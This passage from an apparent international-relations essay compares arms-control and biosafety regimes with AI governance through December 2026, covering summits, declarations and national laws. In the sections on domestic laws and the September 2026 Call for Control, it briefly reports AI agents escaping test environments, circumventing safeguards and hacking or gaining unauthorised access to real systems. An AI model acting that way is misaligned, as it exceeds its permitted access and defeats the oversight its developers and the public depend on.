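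Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American proposal in June 1946, changed it in ways that made Soviet agreement less likely. He wanted swift punishment for violators, with no Security Council veto to protect them. He also wanted a survey of Soviet resources at the start, before the United States had given up much. Andrei Gromyko replied for the Soviet Union with a plan to ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of a treaty taking effect. Each state would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay.

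On 30 December the commission approved a report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none. The *New York Herald Tribune*, in a story that Columbia Journalism School's *1946* reprints, called this a historic agreement. But the Soviet Union and Poland had abstained, and the Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council. According to OSTI, an office of the US Department of Energy, the plan had failed by early 1947.

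Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. The two governments distrusted each other, their interests clashed around the world, and by the middle of 1946 both were negotiating largely for propaganda. Soviet documents published since then support this. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes how Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection in November 1946, after a scientific adviser warned that the Soviet position looked weak without it. Yet in August 1945 he had started a crash programme to build a bomb. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up, and that Stalin did not expect the Americans to give up theirs either. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

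### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Britain, France and China had also tested bombs by the end of 1964, and governments settled for the more modest aim of limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, the UN disarmament office's online text of the 1968 agreement (the NPT), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Only the five permanent members of the Security Council fit this definition. The five promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help others make them, and all other parties promise not to acquire them. In return, all parties keep an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and undertake to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament. The treaty sets no date for disarmament. A party can leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events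 threaten its supreme interests.

Almost every state eventually joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, though France and China waited until 1992. In 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

Every party without nuclear weapons must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verify that nuclear material in peaceful use is not diverted, and 182 of these countries had the required agreements in force by May 2023, according to To Vima, a Greek newspaper. The recognised nuclear powers have no such obligation. For years the IAEA visited the sites that Iraq had declared while Iraq worked on a bomb elsewhere. Inspectors discovered this work only after the Gulf War of 1991. The consultants had predicted something close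 to this in 1946. The IAEA then drew up an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but states may decline to sign it.

John F. Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today, and South Africa dismantled its small arsenal before joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It is hard to say how much of this restraint the treaty produced, because the United States also protected West Germany, Japan and South Korea, and put heavy pressure on South Korea and Taiwan to stop weapons research. Still, a government that wants a bomb now has to deceive inspectors or openly leave a treaty that nearly all other states belong to, and few have tried.

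### The nuclear taboo

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. The American political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes this partly to a taboo, meaning a norm strong enough to make leaders regard using nuclear weapons first as wrong or unthinkable. Fear of retaliation, the obvious alternative explanation, fits some cases badly. The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Korea, when the Soviet Union could barely have struck back, or against North Vietnam and Iraq, which had none. In the American archives, Tannenwald found officials who worried about opinion at home and abroad, and some who had moral objections of their own. In 1953 Dwight Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that they would somehow have to destroy the taboo, which suggests that they felt constrained by it.

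The political scientist T. V. Paul thinks "taboo" is too strong a word and prefers "tradition of non-use". Leaders have kept up this tradition largely because breaking it would damage their country's reputation and set a dangerous precedent. Most nuclear powers also reserve the right to use nuclear weapons first in some circumstances. Deterrence requires them to plan for using the weapons, and people do not normally plan to do things they consider unthinkable.

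Surveys cast doubt on how widely the public shares the nuclear taboo. In 2017 Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino reported on an experiment in which Americans read about an imaginary war with Iran. About six in ten approved of a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians if it saved 20,000 American soldiers. This suggests that public opinion would be a weak restraint in a long and bloody war, though it does not show what a president would do.

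This evidence supports a real inhibition among leaders, but nobody has tested it in desperate circumstances. The taboo's narrowness matters more for technology stewardship. It covers only the use of a weapon, so a government can observe it while building thousands of warheads and storing them carelessly.

### Nuclear arms control in 2026

New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, reports that talks on a replacement had not begun by late September. SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm, estimates in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) that the world had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. It also estimates that China has about 620 and is adding to them faster than any other country. The world total has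 fallen since the Cold War because Russia and the United States dismantled old warheads faster than they deployed new ones, but SIPRI expects it to start rising. The number of warheads available for use has already risen by about 130 in a year, according to Kristensen and Korda (2026) in *World nuclear forces*. In March 2026 France ordered an increase in its arsenal and said it would stop publishing the size.

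The parties to the NPT met for four weeks in the spring of 2026 and failed to agree on a final document, for the third conference in a row. In *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, Flatoff and Kimball (2026) trace the failure mainly to a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on the sentence, but Iran objected to it and wanted the text to condemn American and Israeli attacks on nuclear sites under IAEA safeguards. The five recognised nuclear powers disagreed about much else, but worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft.

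In November 2026 Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The five nuclear powers had said the same in January 2022. The three leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it and announced no arms control talks, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports. China has always rejected three-way cuts, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

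States at the conference still supported the ban on spreading nuclear weapons, even while they fought over Iran, but the promise to disarm is much weaker. The nuclear powers still repeat it in general terms, but their budgets and drafting suggest that they no longer intend to act on it. Friedner Parrat would expect a withdrawal of consent to begin this way.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons. Its parties may not develop, produce or keep germs or toxins whose type or quantity has no peaceful justification. This unusually broad wording covers future agents as well as known ones. Nearly 190 states have joined.

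In 1969 Richard Nixon prepared the way for the Biological Weapons Convention by renouncing American biological weapons. His reasons were mostly strategic. The United States had nuclear weapons and little use for germs, which are hard to aim, and it did not want to show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. A treaty would discourage other countries, and the United States would give up little by signing it. For similar reasons, the American government did not insist on verification, which it also thought impractical. A party that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union, a sponsor of the treaty, had a veto.

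The Soviet Union signed the convention and then enlarged its programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. Much of the work was done by Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and there was no official admission until Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. The secrecy and the meat story show that Soviet leaders knew the norm applied to them, but also that a norm can do little when breaking it is easy to hide and nobody is checking.

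Governments tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention in talks that began in 1995. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching determined cheats. In 2022 the parties set up a working group whose mandate includes compliance and verification, according to CBW Events, a website that follows the talks. Progress has been slow, and at a session in 2026 delegates were still arguing over how to choose the members of a scientific advisory body. CBW Events reported that only the United States did not join a consensus on the disputed wording. The treaty's promise to share biology for peaceful purposes has a similar weakness. *BWC Article X* (2025) attributes it to the lack of a protocol and institutional support, which leaves each state to decide what the promise requires.

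### Chemical weapons

Revulsion at poison gas after the First World War led to the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of chemical and biological weapons but not their possession. Armies went on stockpiling gas. Iraq used it on a large scale in the 1980s, against Iran and against Kurdish civilians.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993, bans the possession and use of chemical weapons and requires members to destroy any they have. All but four states have joined. Each member declares its stocks and relevant factories to the OPCW, an organisation in The Hague whose inspectors watch the destruction and visit civilian chemical plants. Much as under the Montreal Protocol, members may not trade certain chemicals with non-members. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of almost any site in another member's territory, though none ever has.

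Eight countries declared chemical weapons stockpiles totalling about 72,000 tonnes. The United States destroyed the last of these weapons in Kentucky in July 2023, eleven years after the final deadline set under the Chemical Weapons Convention. This is the only time states have verifiably eliminated an entire declared category of weapons of mass destruction.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has been less effective against undeclared weapons. Syria joined in 2013, after a nerve gas attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, but it hid part of its arsenal and used chemical weapons again. Britain blamed Russia for poisoning a former spy with a nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018. Both governments denied the accusations. In 2021 the convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights, a heavier penalty than any state has faced over its greenhouse gas emissions.

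Timing explains much of the contrast with biological weapons. By 1990 the Cold War was ending, and the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to destroy most of their own chemical weapons. Generals no longer valued gas highly, since protective suits had made it less effective against a modern army. Large chemical arsenals are also easier to count than frozen biological cultures. Chemical companies helped design the inspections and preferred them to losing export markets.

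### Modified organisms

The Cartagena Protocol of 2000 came out of environmental politics, as a supplement to the biodiversity convention opened at Rio. It covers living organisms altered through modern biotechnology, such as seeds with added genes. Before a company first exports such seeds to a country for planting, that country must be notified and consent, normally on the basis of a risk assessment. In line with the precautionary principle, it may refuse even if the science is uncertain. Grain for food or animal feed, which makes up most of the trade, has a much lighter procedure. Exporting countries insisted on this after blocking an earlier draft in 1999.

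One clause of the protocol comes closer to technology stewardship than anything in the weapons treaties. It requires parties to ensure that people develop, handle and release any modified organism in ways that prevent or reduce risks to biodiversity, taking human health into account. A state therefore has to supervise its own laboratories and companies, and useful technology remains legal under that supervision. The clause gives few details, and most of the protocol is about trade.

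More than 170 parties have joined the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, but the United States, Canada and Argentina, which all grow and export large amounts of genetically modified crops, have not. Compliance is checked mainly through national reports and a committee that offers help and advice. Governments also post their laws and decisions in an online clearing-house, which Rabitz (2023), in *Technology and International Institutions*, cites as a way to reduce uncertainty about a technology. States tend to share too little information on their own, because gathering it is expensive and publishing it may help a competitor.

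The protocol gave many developing countries their first biosafety laws, but it has had limited influence on countries that stayed out. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel ruled against European delays in approving modified crops. It declined to take the protocol into account because the complainants, the United States, Canada and Argentina, were not bound by it.

### How the four cases do on the tests

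| Test | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons | Modified organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General acceptance | Strong on non-proliferation, weak on disarmament | Strong | Strong | Wide, without several big exporters |
| Secondary institutions | NPT and a large inspectorate | Convention with a tiny staff | Convention and a strong inspectorate | Protocol, clearing-house and advisory committee |
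| Embedding in states | Deep in countries without the weapons | Laws in many countries, but little checking | Deep, with some serious violations | Biosafety laws, unevenly enforced |
| Effect on older institutions | Gave great powers a special status and limited others' sovereignty | Small | Opened military and private sites to inspectors | Small effect on trade |

Several of these norms are well established within their own fields. The ban on chemical weapons does better than environmental stewardship on the third test, because governments destroyed expensive weapons and let foreigners observe. The nuclear regime had the larger effect on an older institution, great power management. The NPT strengthened that institution by giving five great powers a recognised nuclear status in exchange for a promise to disarm, whereas Bernstein found that nobody had offered the great powers special rights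 in exchange for protecting the environment. The treaty also made the five powers' record on disarmament a lasting grievance among other states.

A general duty of care does much worse on the same tests. In 1975 the UN General Assembly declared that all states should protect people from the harmful effects of misused science and technology. This is about as close as governments came to stating the core of technology stewardship. No treaty or organisation grew out of the declaration, and few people remember it, so the duty fails the second test and probably the first. Without a widely acknowledged general duty, there is little to assess under the other two tests.

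Some narrower agreements require care. After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, states agreed to warn one another of nuclear accidents, and in 1994 they adopted a convention on the safety of nuclear power stations. Rabitz lists this convention among several treaties on nuclear safety, waste and liability. He argues that a technology's danger comes from the whole system around it, including operators, regulators and waste sites, as well as from the machine itself. The safety treaties reflect this view, whereas the weapons bans mostly separate forbidden purposes from permitted ones.

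Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004 is the strongest evidence against the claim that states built only separate regimes. It requires every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state actors, and to control the materials for making them. This single duty covers three technologies and extends to private laboratories and companies everywhere. But it is limited to three known types of weapon, and it does not cover what states do with their own. The Council also imposed it without waiting for a negotiated treaty, in response to the terrorist attacks of September 2001 and the exposure of a Pakistani nuclear smuggling network. The resolution is therefore weak evidence that states in general had come to hold the value.

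### Security bargains and social movements

Campaigners and scientists brought environmental stewardship to governments, but security seems to have played a larger part in the weapons treaties. The nuclear powers had an obvious interest in keeping other countries from getting the bomb, and many countries without it wanted assurance that their neighbours would not get it either. Nixon gave up biological weapons, which he did not need. The Chemical Weapons Convention became possible only when the Cold War ended, although people had by then been revolted by gas for seventy years. If public demand had been the main cause, one would expect the treaties to follow the strongest campaigns. Yet around a million people marched in New York in 1982 for a freeze on nuclear weapons, and governments never agreed to one.

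But campaigners and scientists did more than this suggests. The physicist Niels Bohr warned Churchill and Roosevelt of a nuclear arms race in 1944, before anyone had tested an atomic bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe describe how atomic scientists formed organisations after the war to press for international control, and how their prestige won them a hearing in the press and in government. The plan proposed in 1946 was rejected, but without these scientists it might not have existed.

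The best example of norm transfer is the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. In the late 1950s thousands of scientists signed a petition by the chemist Linus Pauling to end testing. Mothers joined the protests, and in 1961 researchers reported radioactive strontium from fallout in children's teeth. The American, Soviet and British governments also had strategic reasons for a ban, especially after the Cuban missile crisis. Public pressure won the part of a ban that hindered their weapons programmes least, since they could keep testing underground, where the fallout was mostly out of sight.

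Scientists also influenced the decision on biological weapons. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, lobbied Nixon's advisers, and the public was already alarmed because an army test of nerve agent in Utah had apparently killed thousands of sheep in 1968. In 1975 biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed on safety rules for their own experiments with recombinant DNA, and several governments then turned these rules into official guidelines. In 2017 campaigners and non-nuclear states used methods that had worked for landmines to secure a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

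The hypothesis about security therefore needs a qualification. Movements helped make certain weapons shameful, and in the Cartagena Protocol environmentalists applied their own norm directly to the control of a technology. But where military power was at stake, governments usually accepted a binding duty only once they thought the weapon was of little use to them or that others would be restrained more than they were. This helps explain why the duties stayed separate, since governments faced a different bargain over each technology. It also helps explain why no lasting campaign arose for the general duty. People marched against fallout and the bomb, and others campaigned against modified crops, but few could have said what they wanted governments to do about dangerous technology in general.

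## AI from 2023 to December 2026, judged by the same tests

Scientists were the first to call for a duty of care over AI, as they had been for the environment, but the call reached governments much faster. In March 2023 an open letter asked laboratories to stop training their most powerful models for six months, but none did. In May hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had done much of the research behind modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which were building powerful models. By November, 28 governments had sent representatives to Bletchley Park in England to discuss the danger, whereas Paul Sarasin had needed three years to bring 17 states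 to Bern.

### Whether there is a mass movement

Campaigners have since asked for restrictions as well as attention. In September 2025 the Global Call for AI Red Lines urged governments to agree on enforceable limits for AI by the end of 2026. Its *Individual Signatories* list includes the heads of two campaign groups, ControlAI and PauseAI US, and the founder of Z.ai, a Chinese developer. A month later the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental work. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence was safe and the public strongly supported it. More than 100,000 people signed the statement. As of early December 2026, governments have not agreed on any general red lines.

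Polls show wide unease about AI. When the Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries about its growing use in the spring of 2025, 34% in the median country were more concerned than excited, 16% were more excited than concerned, and most of the rest felt both equally. Half of Americans were more concerned than excited. Gallup found that year that 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development.

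But giving a pollster such an answer takes little effort, and few people have done more than that. About 60 people came to PauseAI's demonstration outside Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025, whereas some 20 million Americans took part in the first Earth Day in April 1970. In Falkner's account, governments changed course once environmentalism could affect elections, and there is little sign so far that fear of dangerous AI has driven a governing party from power anywhere. The public is receptive, unlike Sarasin's, but its concern has not yet become an organised mass movement.

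The clearest votes against the AI industry were about data centres rather than the dangers of AI models. On 3 November 2026 American voters decided 41 local measures on data centres in 10 states, by CNBC's count, and Political Wire reported that they sided against the data centres in nearly every one. According to Capital B, a news organisation that covered the campaigns, opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution, which are long-standing local environmental concerns. A town can reject a data centre without asking anyone to build safer models, and the developer can look for another site.

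The votes could still matter later. Environmentalism also gained support from people who had noticed dead fish in their own lake, but writers like Carson and Odén had to persuade them that the lake was part of a much larger problem. Nobody has yet linked local complaints about data centres to dangerous AI in this way. Doing so would be harder, because mercury in a fish is an example of the wider danger, while a higher electricity bill has nothing to do with whether people can control a model.

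Religious leaders have become involved early. Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI. His predecessor Francis published an encyclical on the environment in 2015, 43 years after the Stockholm conference. According to Catholic World News, Leo told a group of AI scientists in October 2026 that many of the ethical principles were already known, but that the world lacked institutions, especially international ones, to put them into practice. He also said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight. The Church has about 1.4 billion members, so this message could reach far more people than any campaign group can. However, the encyclical covers much more than catastrophic risk, and Catholics do not always vote as popes advise.

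### What the laboratories ask for

The companies that make AI are among those asking for limits on it. The leading AI laboratories were warning about their own product before most governments had thought about it, whereas DuPont fought the science of ozone depletion for about a decade before it supported international rules.

On 23 September 2026 three company heads and Bengio briefed the UN Security Council. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI said that companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they could align it, monitor it and keep it safe. He asked for common standards and a fast way to report incidents. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also suggested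 methods for verifying compliance. Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, wanted a shared definition of an AI incident and international agreements that promote systems that are safe by design.

Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman went further on 30 November. As The Next Web reported, they proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. They suggested basing the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Four days later Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to cooperate but objected that the measure is easy to game and misses much of what makes a model capable.

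This proposal is mainly for an agreement among companies. That would be useful if it worked, but a primary institution exists mainly among states, and the proposal would not by itself give any state a duty. Rules can also protect established firms from new competitors, which some European officials suspected was DuPont's aim. But DuPont could hope to sell substitutes for CFCs, while a laboratory that accepts a cap on capability has nothing comparable to sell. This makes the laboratory's motives somewhat less suspect and its promise harder to keep.

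The industry is also divided. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that figures linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead.

### Laws at home

The leading industrialised countries accepted a broad duty to protect the environment at home before they asked other countries to accept one. The European Union has come closest to doing this for AI. Its AI Act of 2024 requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale, and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

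The first serious use of these powers may be close. On 4 December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to formally investigate Anthropic and OpenAI after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such tests.

The United States has no comparable federal law, but states have filled part of the gap. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, tell the state about critical safety incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than US$1 billion of damage, in a single incident. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025. That month, Donald Trump ordered the Justice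 Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

China regulated AI early, though largely for reasons other than concern about dangerous AI. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to keep its output in line with "core socialist values", and those whose services might influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Labelling of AI-generated content became compulsory in September 2025. That month, a voluntary, government-backed safety framework listed loss of human control among the risks of AI. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 commit the state to monitoring AI risks but give little detail.

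Whom these laws protect matters for technology stewardship. The AI Act requires companies to deal with systemic risks "at Union level", and it excludes military systems. China's 2023 rules do not apply to a company that develops a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. A European or Chinese laboratory could therefore meet its main obligations at home and still export something dangerous. California's definition of catastrophe has no such geographical limit, but California is not a sovereign state and cannot accept a duty to other countries.

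A few governments have thus accepted part of the domestic duty. This roughly matches the second step of norm transfer. These laws contain almost nothing like the duty that Principle 21 created, to prevent harm to people abroad.

International bodies began acting on AI before domestic law was in place. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) cites a Council of Europe inventory in which international organisations launched 166 AI initiatives between 2015 and 2021, and national authorities launched 154. It describes the result as a "regime complex", a set of partly overlapping arrangements with no central institution. Preparations for the Stockholm conference also ran ahead of domestic law in many countries, but they were all directed at a single event.

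### What governments have declared together

The second paragraph of the Stockholm declaration calls environmental protection "the duty of all Governments". None of the main AI declarations contains an equivalent sentence. Their wording shows how close governments have come to making such a statement, and whom they have preferred to hold responsible.

At Bletchley in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They said that many of AI's risks were international and so best addressed through international cooperation. They placed "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety on those developing the models. Governments resolved to work together and to support research, but the declaration did not make them answerable for harm that laboratories on their territory cause to people in other countries.

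The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in March 2024, without a vote. The United States drafted it, and more than 120 countries co-sponsored it. One paragraph "calls upon" all member states, and others where applicable, to "refrain from or cease the use of" AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights. This is worded as a request, but it comes nearer to a duty of all states than anything at Bletchley. However, it applies an existing primary institution, human rights, to AI, and the resolution covers only civilian AI.

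Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds three ideas in such texts. Governments present AI as the start of a new era, treat its spread as inevitable, and pair every risk with an opportunity. This pairing resembles what Bernstein called the compromise of liberal environmentalism, but environmentalists argued against growth for years before that compromise, while diplomats wrote one into the AI declarations from the beginning. Pairing risks with opportunities makes the texts easy to sign, but it also lets a government act on one and neglect the other.

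At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop a model if they could not keep its risks below an agreed threshold. Later summits paid less attention to AI's dangers. At Paris in February 2025, 58 countries, including China but not the United States or Britain, signed a statement in favour of "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence institute RUSI, describes discussions of risk as "not so much deprioritised as excised", with talks on company safety frameworks taking place in nearby hotels. At New Delhi in February 2026, more than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a voluntary declaration that dealt mostly with access to AI and its benefits.

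The danger returned to the agenda in the second half of 2026. On 21 September the office of Finland's president published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), signed by leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries and by the president of the European Commission. The signatories referred to recent cases in which AI systems had circumvented safeguards during testing and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They wrote that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". They asked companies to accept compulsory testing before release, and asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI crosses capability thresholds.

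This sentence is the best candidate so far for the stable core of a duty of care over AI, as the ethic of care is for environmental stewardship. It is short, it applies to every country's AI, and people who disagree about almost everything else could accept it. But it describes how AI must be without settling who has to keep it that way, so a government could agree with it fully and still regard the job as the companies'.

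The Paris Call of 9 November, which France organised, is more detailed. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) refers to "our collective responsibility to protect citizens, businesses and institutions", but companies and researchers share that responsibility with states. Developers promise to disclose known risks and to install mechanisms for shutting their models down, including during training. Policymakers recognise that legal frameworks need to clarify who is accountable for large-scale damage, "including where harm crosses borders".

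In Principle 21, governments declared in 1972 that each state was responsible for preventing damage to other states from activities under its control. In 2026 a few governments recognised a need for clearer law on a related subject, partly to give AI companies legal certainty. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, notes that the Call sets no shared limits on risk and that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks it is too weak.

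UN Secretary-General António Guterres made the most ambitious request. At the close of an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November, he urged member states to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, under independent oversight. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested starting with agreed safety measures, testing and basic oversight requirements. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also asked countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses. The next day he told the Security Council that AI makers should be as accountable as those in aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

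A secretary-general can propose a duty but cannot accept it for states. In 2023 Guterres asked for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, and in November 2026 he was still asking governments to start negotiating one.

### Who has signed and who has not

| Text | Accepted by | Main absentees | Who is to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Russia, most developing countries | Mainly developers |
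| General Assembly resolution, March 2024 | All UN members, without a vote | None | States and others, to protect human rights |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | 58 countries, including China | United States, Britain | Everyone, in general terms |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China | Few large states | Everyone, voluntarily |
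| Call for Control, September 2026 | Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission | United States, China, India, Japan, France, Britain | Companies first, then governments |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Nine states and about ten companies | United States, China, Google, Meta | Companies and policymakers |

The more a text has required of governments, the fewer have signed it, though the two lists from late 2026 should be read with caution. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*, which noted France's absence from the September call, warned readers not to treat a missing signature as opposition. France held its own meeting seven weeks later. The Paris Call also gained signatories after its launch. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states, while the Dutch government's list the next day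 has nine, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. The French and Dutch versions also commit the signatories to urgent results on verification, a word missing from the Canadian version.

The September 2026 call began much as the Stockholm conference had. Finland and Norway, two small, rich Nordic countries with active diplomats, led it and recruited Kenya, South Africa, Singapore, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates. Sweden had likewise worked through the UN and sought support from poorer countries. But Sweden could win a unanimous vote for a conference because no country had to give anything up by attending. Finland and Norway asked for verification, which governments have resisted since Gromyko responded to the Baruch Plan in 1946.

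China's absence differs from the American one. At the Security Council in September, China's ambassador called for solidarity and for giving development and safety equal weight, according to the Chinese-language news report *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026). China prefers to act through the UN, where it has many allies, and in July 2025 it proposed a new world organisation for cooperation on AI. The Russian representative said that people must keep control of AI but that each state should choose its own controls. This position includes Principle 21's protection of sovereignty but not its responsibility to avoid harming others.

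### The American position

The United States helped to start this process and then turned against much of it. Under Joe Biden, it signed the Bletchley Declaration and sponsored the General Assembly resolution. Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI safety on his first day back in office. At the Paris summit three weeks later, Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could hold the industry back. Britain also refused to sign the Paris statement, but for different reasons. ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement* reports that Britain found the text unclear on global governance and objected that it did not address national security, so Britain wanted the statement to cover danger more fully.

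The United States then took its opposition to the UN. In August 2025 the General Assembly created, by consensus, a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 states voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

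In September 2026 Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. He also gathered leading executives to sign an agreement that, according to The Brussels Times, relied mainly on self-regulation. At the Security Council on 23 September his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that rapid progress in AI was no reason to pause. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) summarised the American position as rejecting international controls.

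Trump's tone then softened. On 4 October he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under the director of national intelligence. In early November, according to Reuters, he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the Paris meeting on 9 November, though the United States did not sign. But on 19 November, according to Bloomberg, Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management and that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

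One can read this as plain rejection or, more generously, as a sign that the government has begun to make excuses. Saying that guardrails are acceptable unless China gets ahead is close to pleading special circumstances, which partly concedes the rule. But that excuse may never expire, since each country can always say that the other is too close behind. Friedner Parrat's idea of withdrawn consent does not quite fit, because states had not yet accepted a duty that the United States could abandon. The American government has withdrawn its support from a norm while it is still forming, when great powers can most easily stop it.

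### What the English School has written about AI

English School scholars have written some work on AI, but not mainly as a possible object of stewardship. In a short chapter of *Artificial Intelligence and International Relations Theories*, Ndzendze and Marwala (2023) use the school's distinction between an international system and an international society to explain why states share technology with some countries and withhold it from others. In their view, "AI communities" are forming along lines of identity and alliance. The United States seeks exclusive cooperation with its allies, China and Russia are building their own sphere, and most other states are in between, much like the non-aligned countries of the Cold War.

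A November 2026 agreement supports them. The United States and eight partners agreed to protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), which relays a *Financial Times* report. The American government does sign this kind of AI agreement, which concerns protection from a rival. The signatories of the September call fit the theory less well. Germany and Canada signed with Türkiye, Kazakhstan and South Africa, and the leaders of both supposed communities did not sign.

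Ndzendze and Marwala also argue that the school has to make more room for technology companies, because these firms have made themselves indispensable and can play states off against one another by moving between international societies. The Paris Call is an example, since company heads signed it alongside presidents and prime ministers. Natorski would answer that states still decide. Companies and campaigners attend the talks, but governments set the agenda, negotiate the texts and handle any implementation.

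Ndzendze and Marwala do not propose that care over AI is, or is becoming, a primary institution. Buzan's *Making Global Society* (2023), which retells human history through primary institutions, does not seem to propose it either, and no other well-known work of the school appears to. Falkner and Buzan devised their four lines of inquiry for the environment, so applying them to AI goes beyond anything they have claimed.

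### How AI does on the four tests

| Test | Evidence for | Evidence against | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
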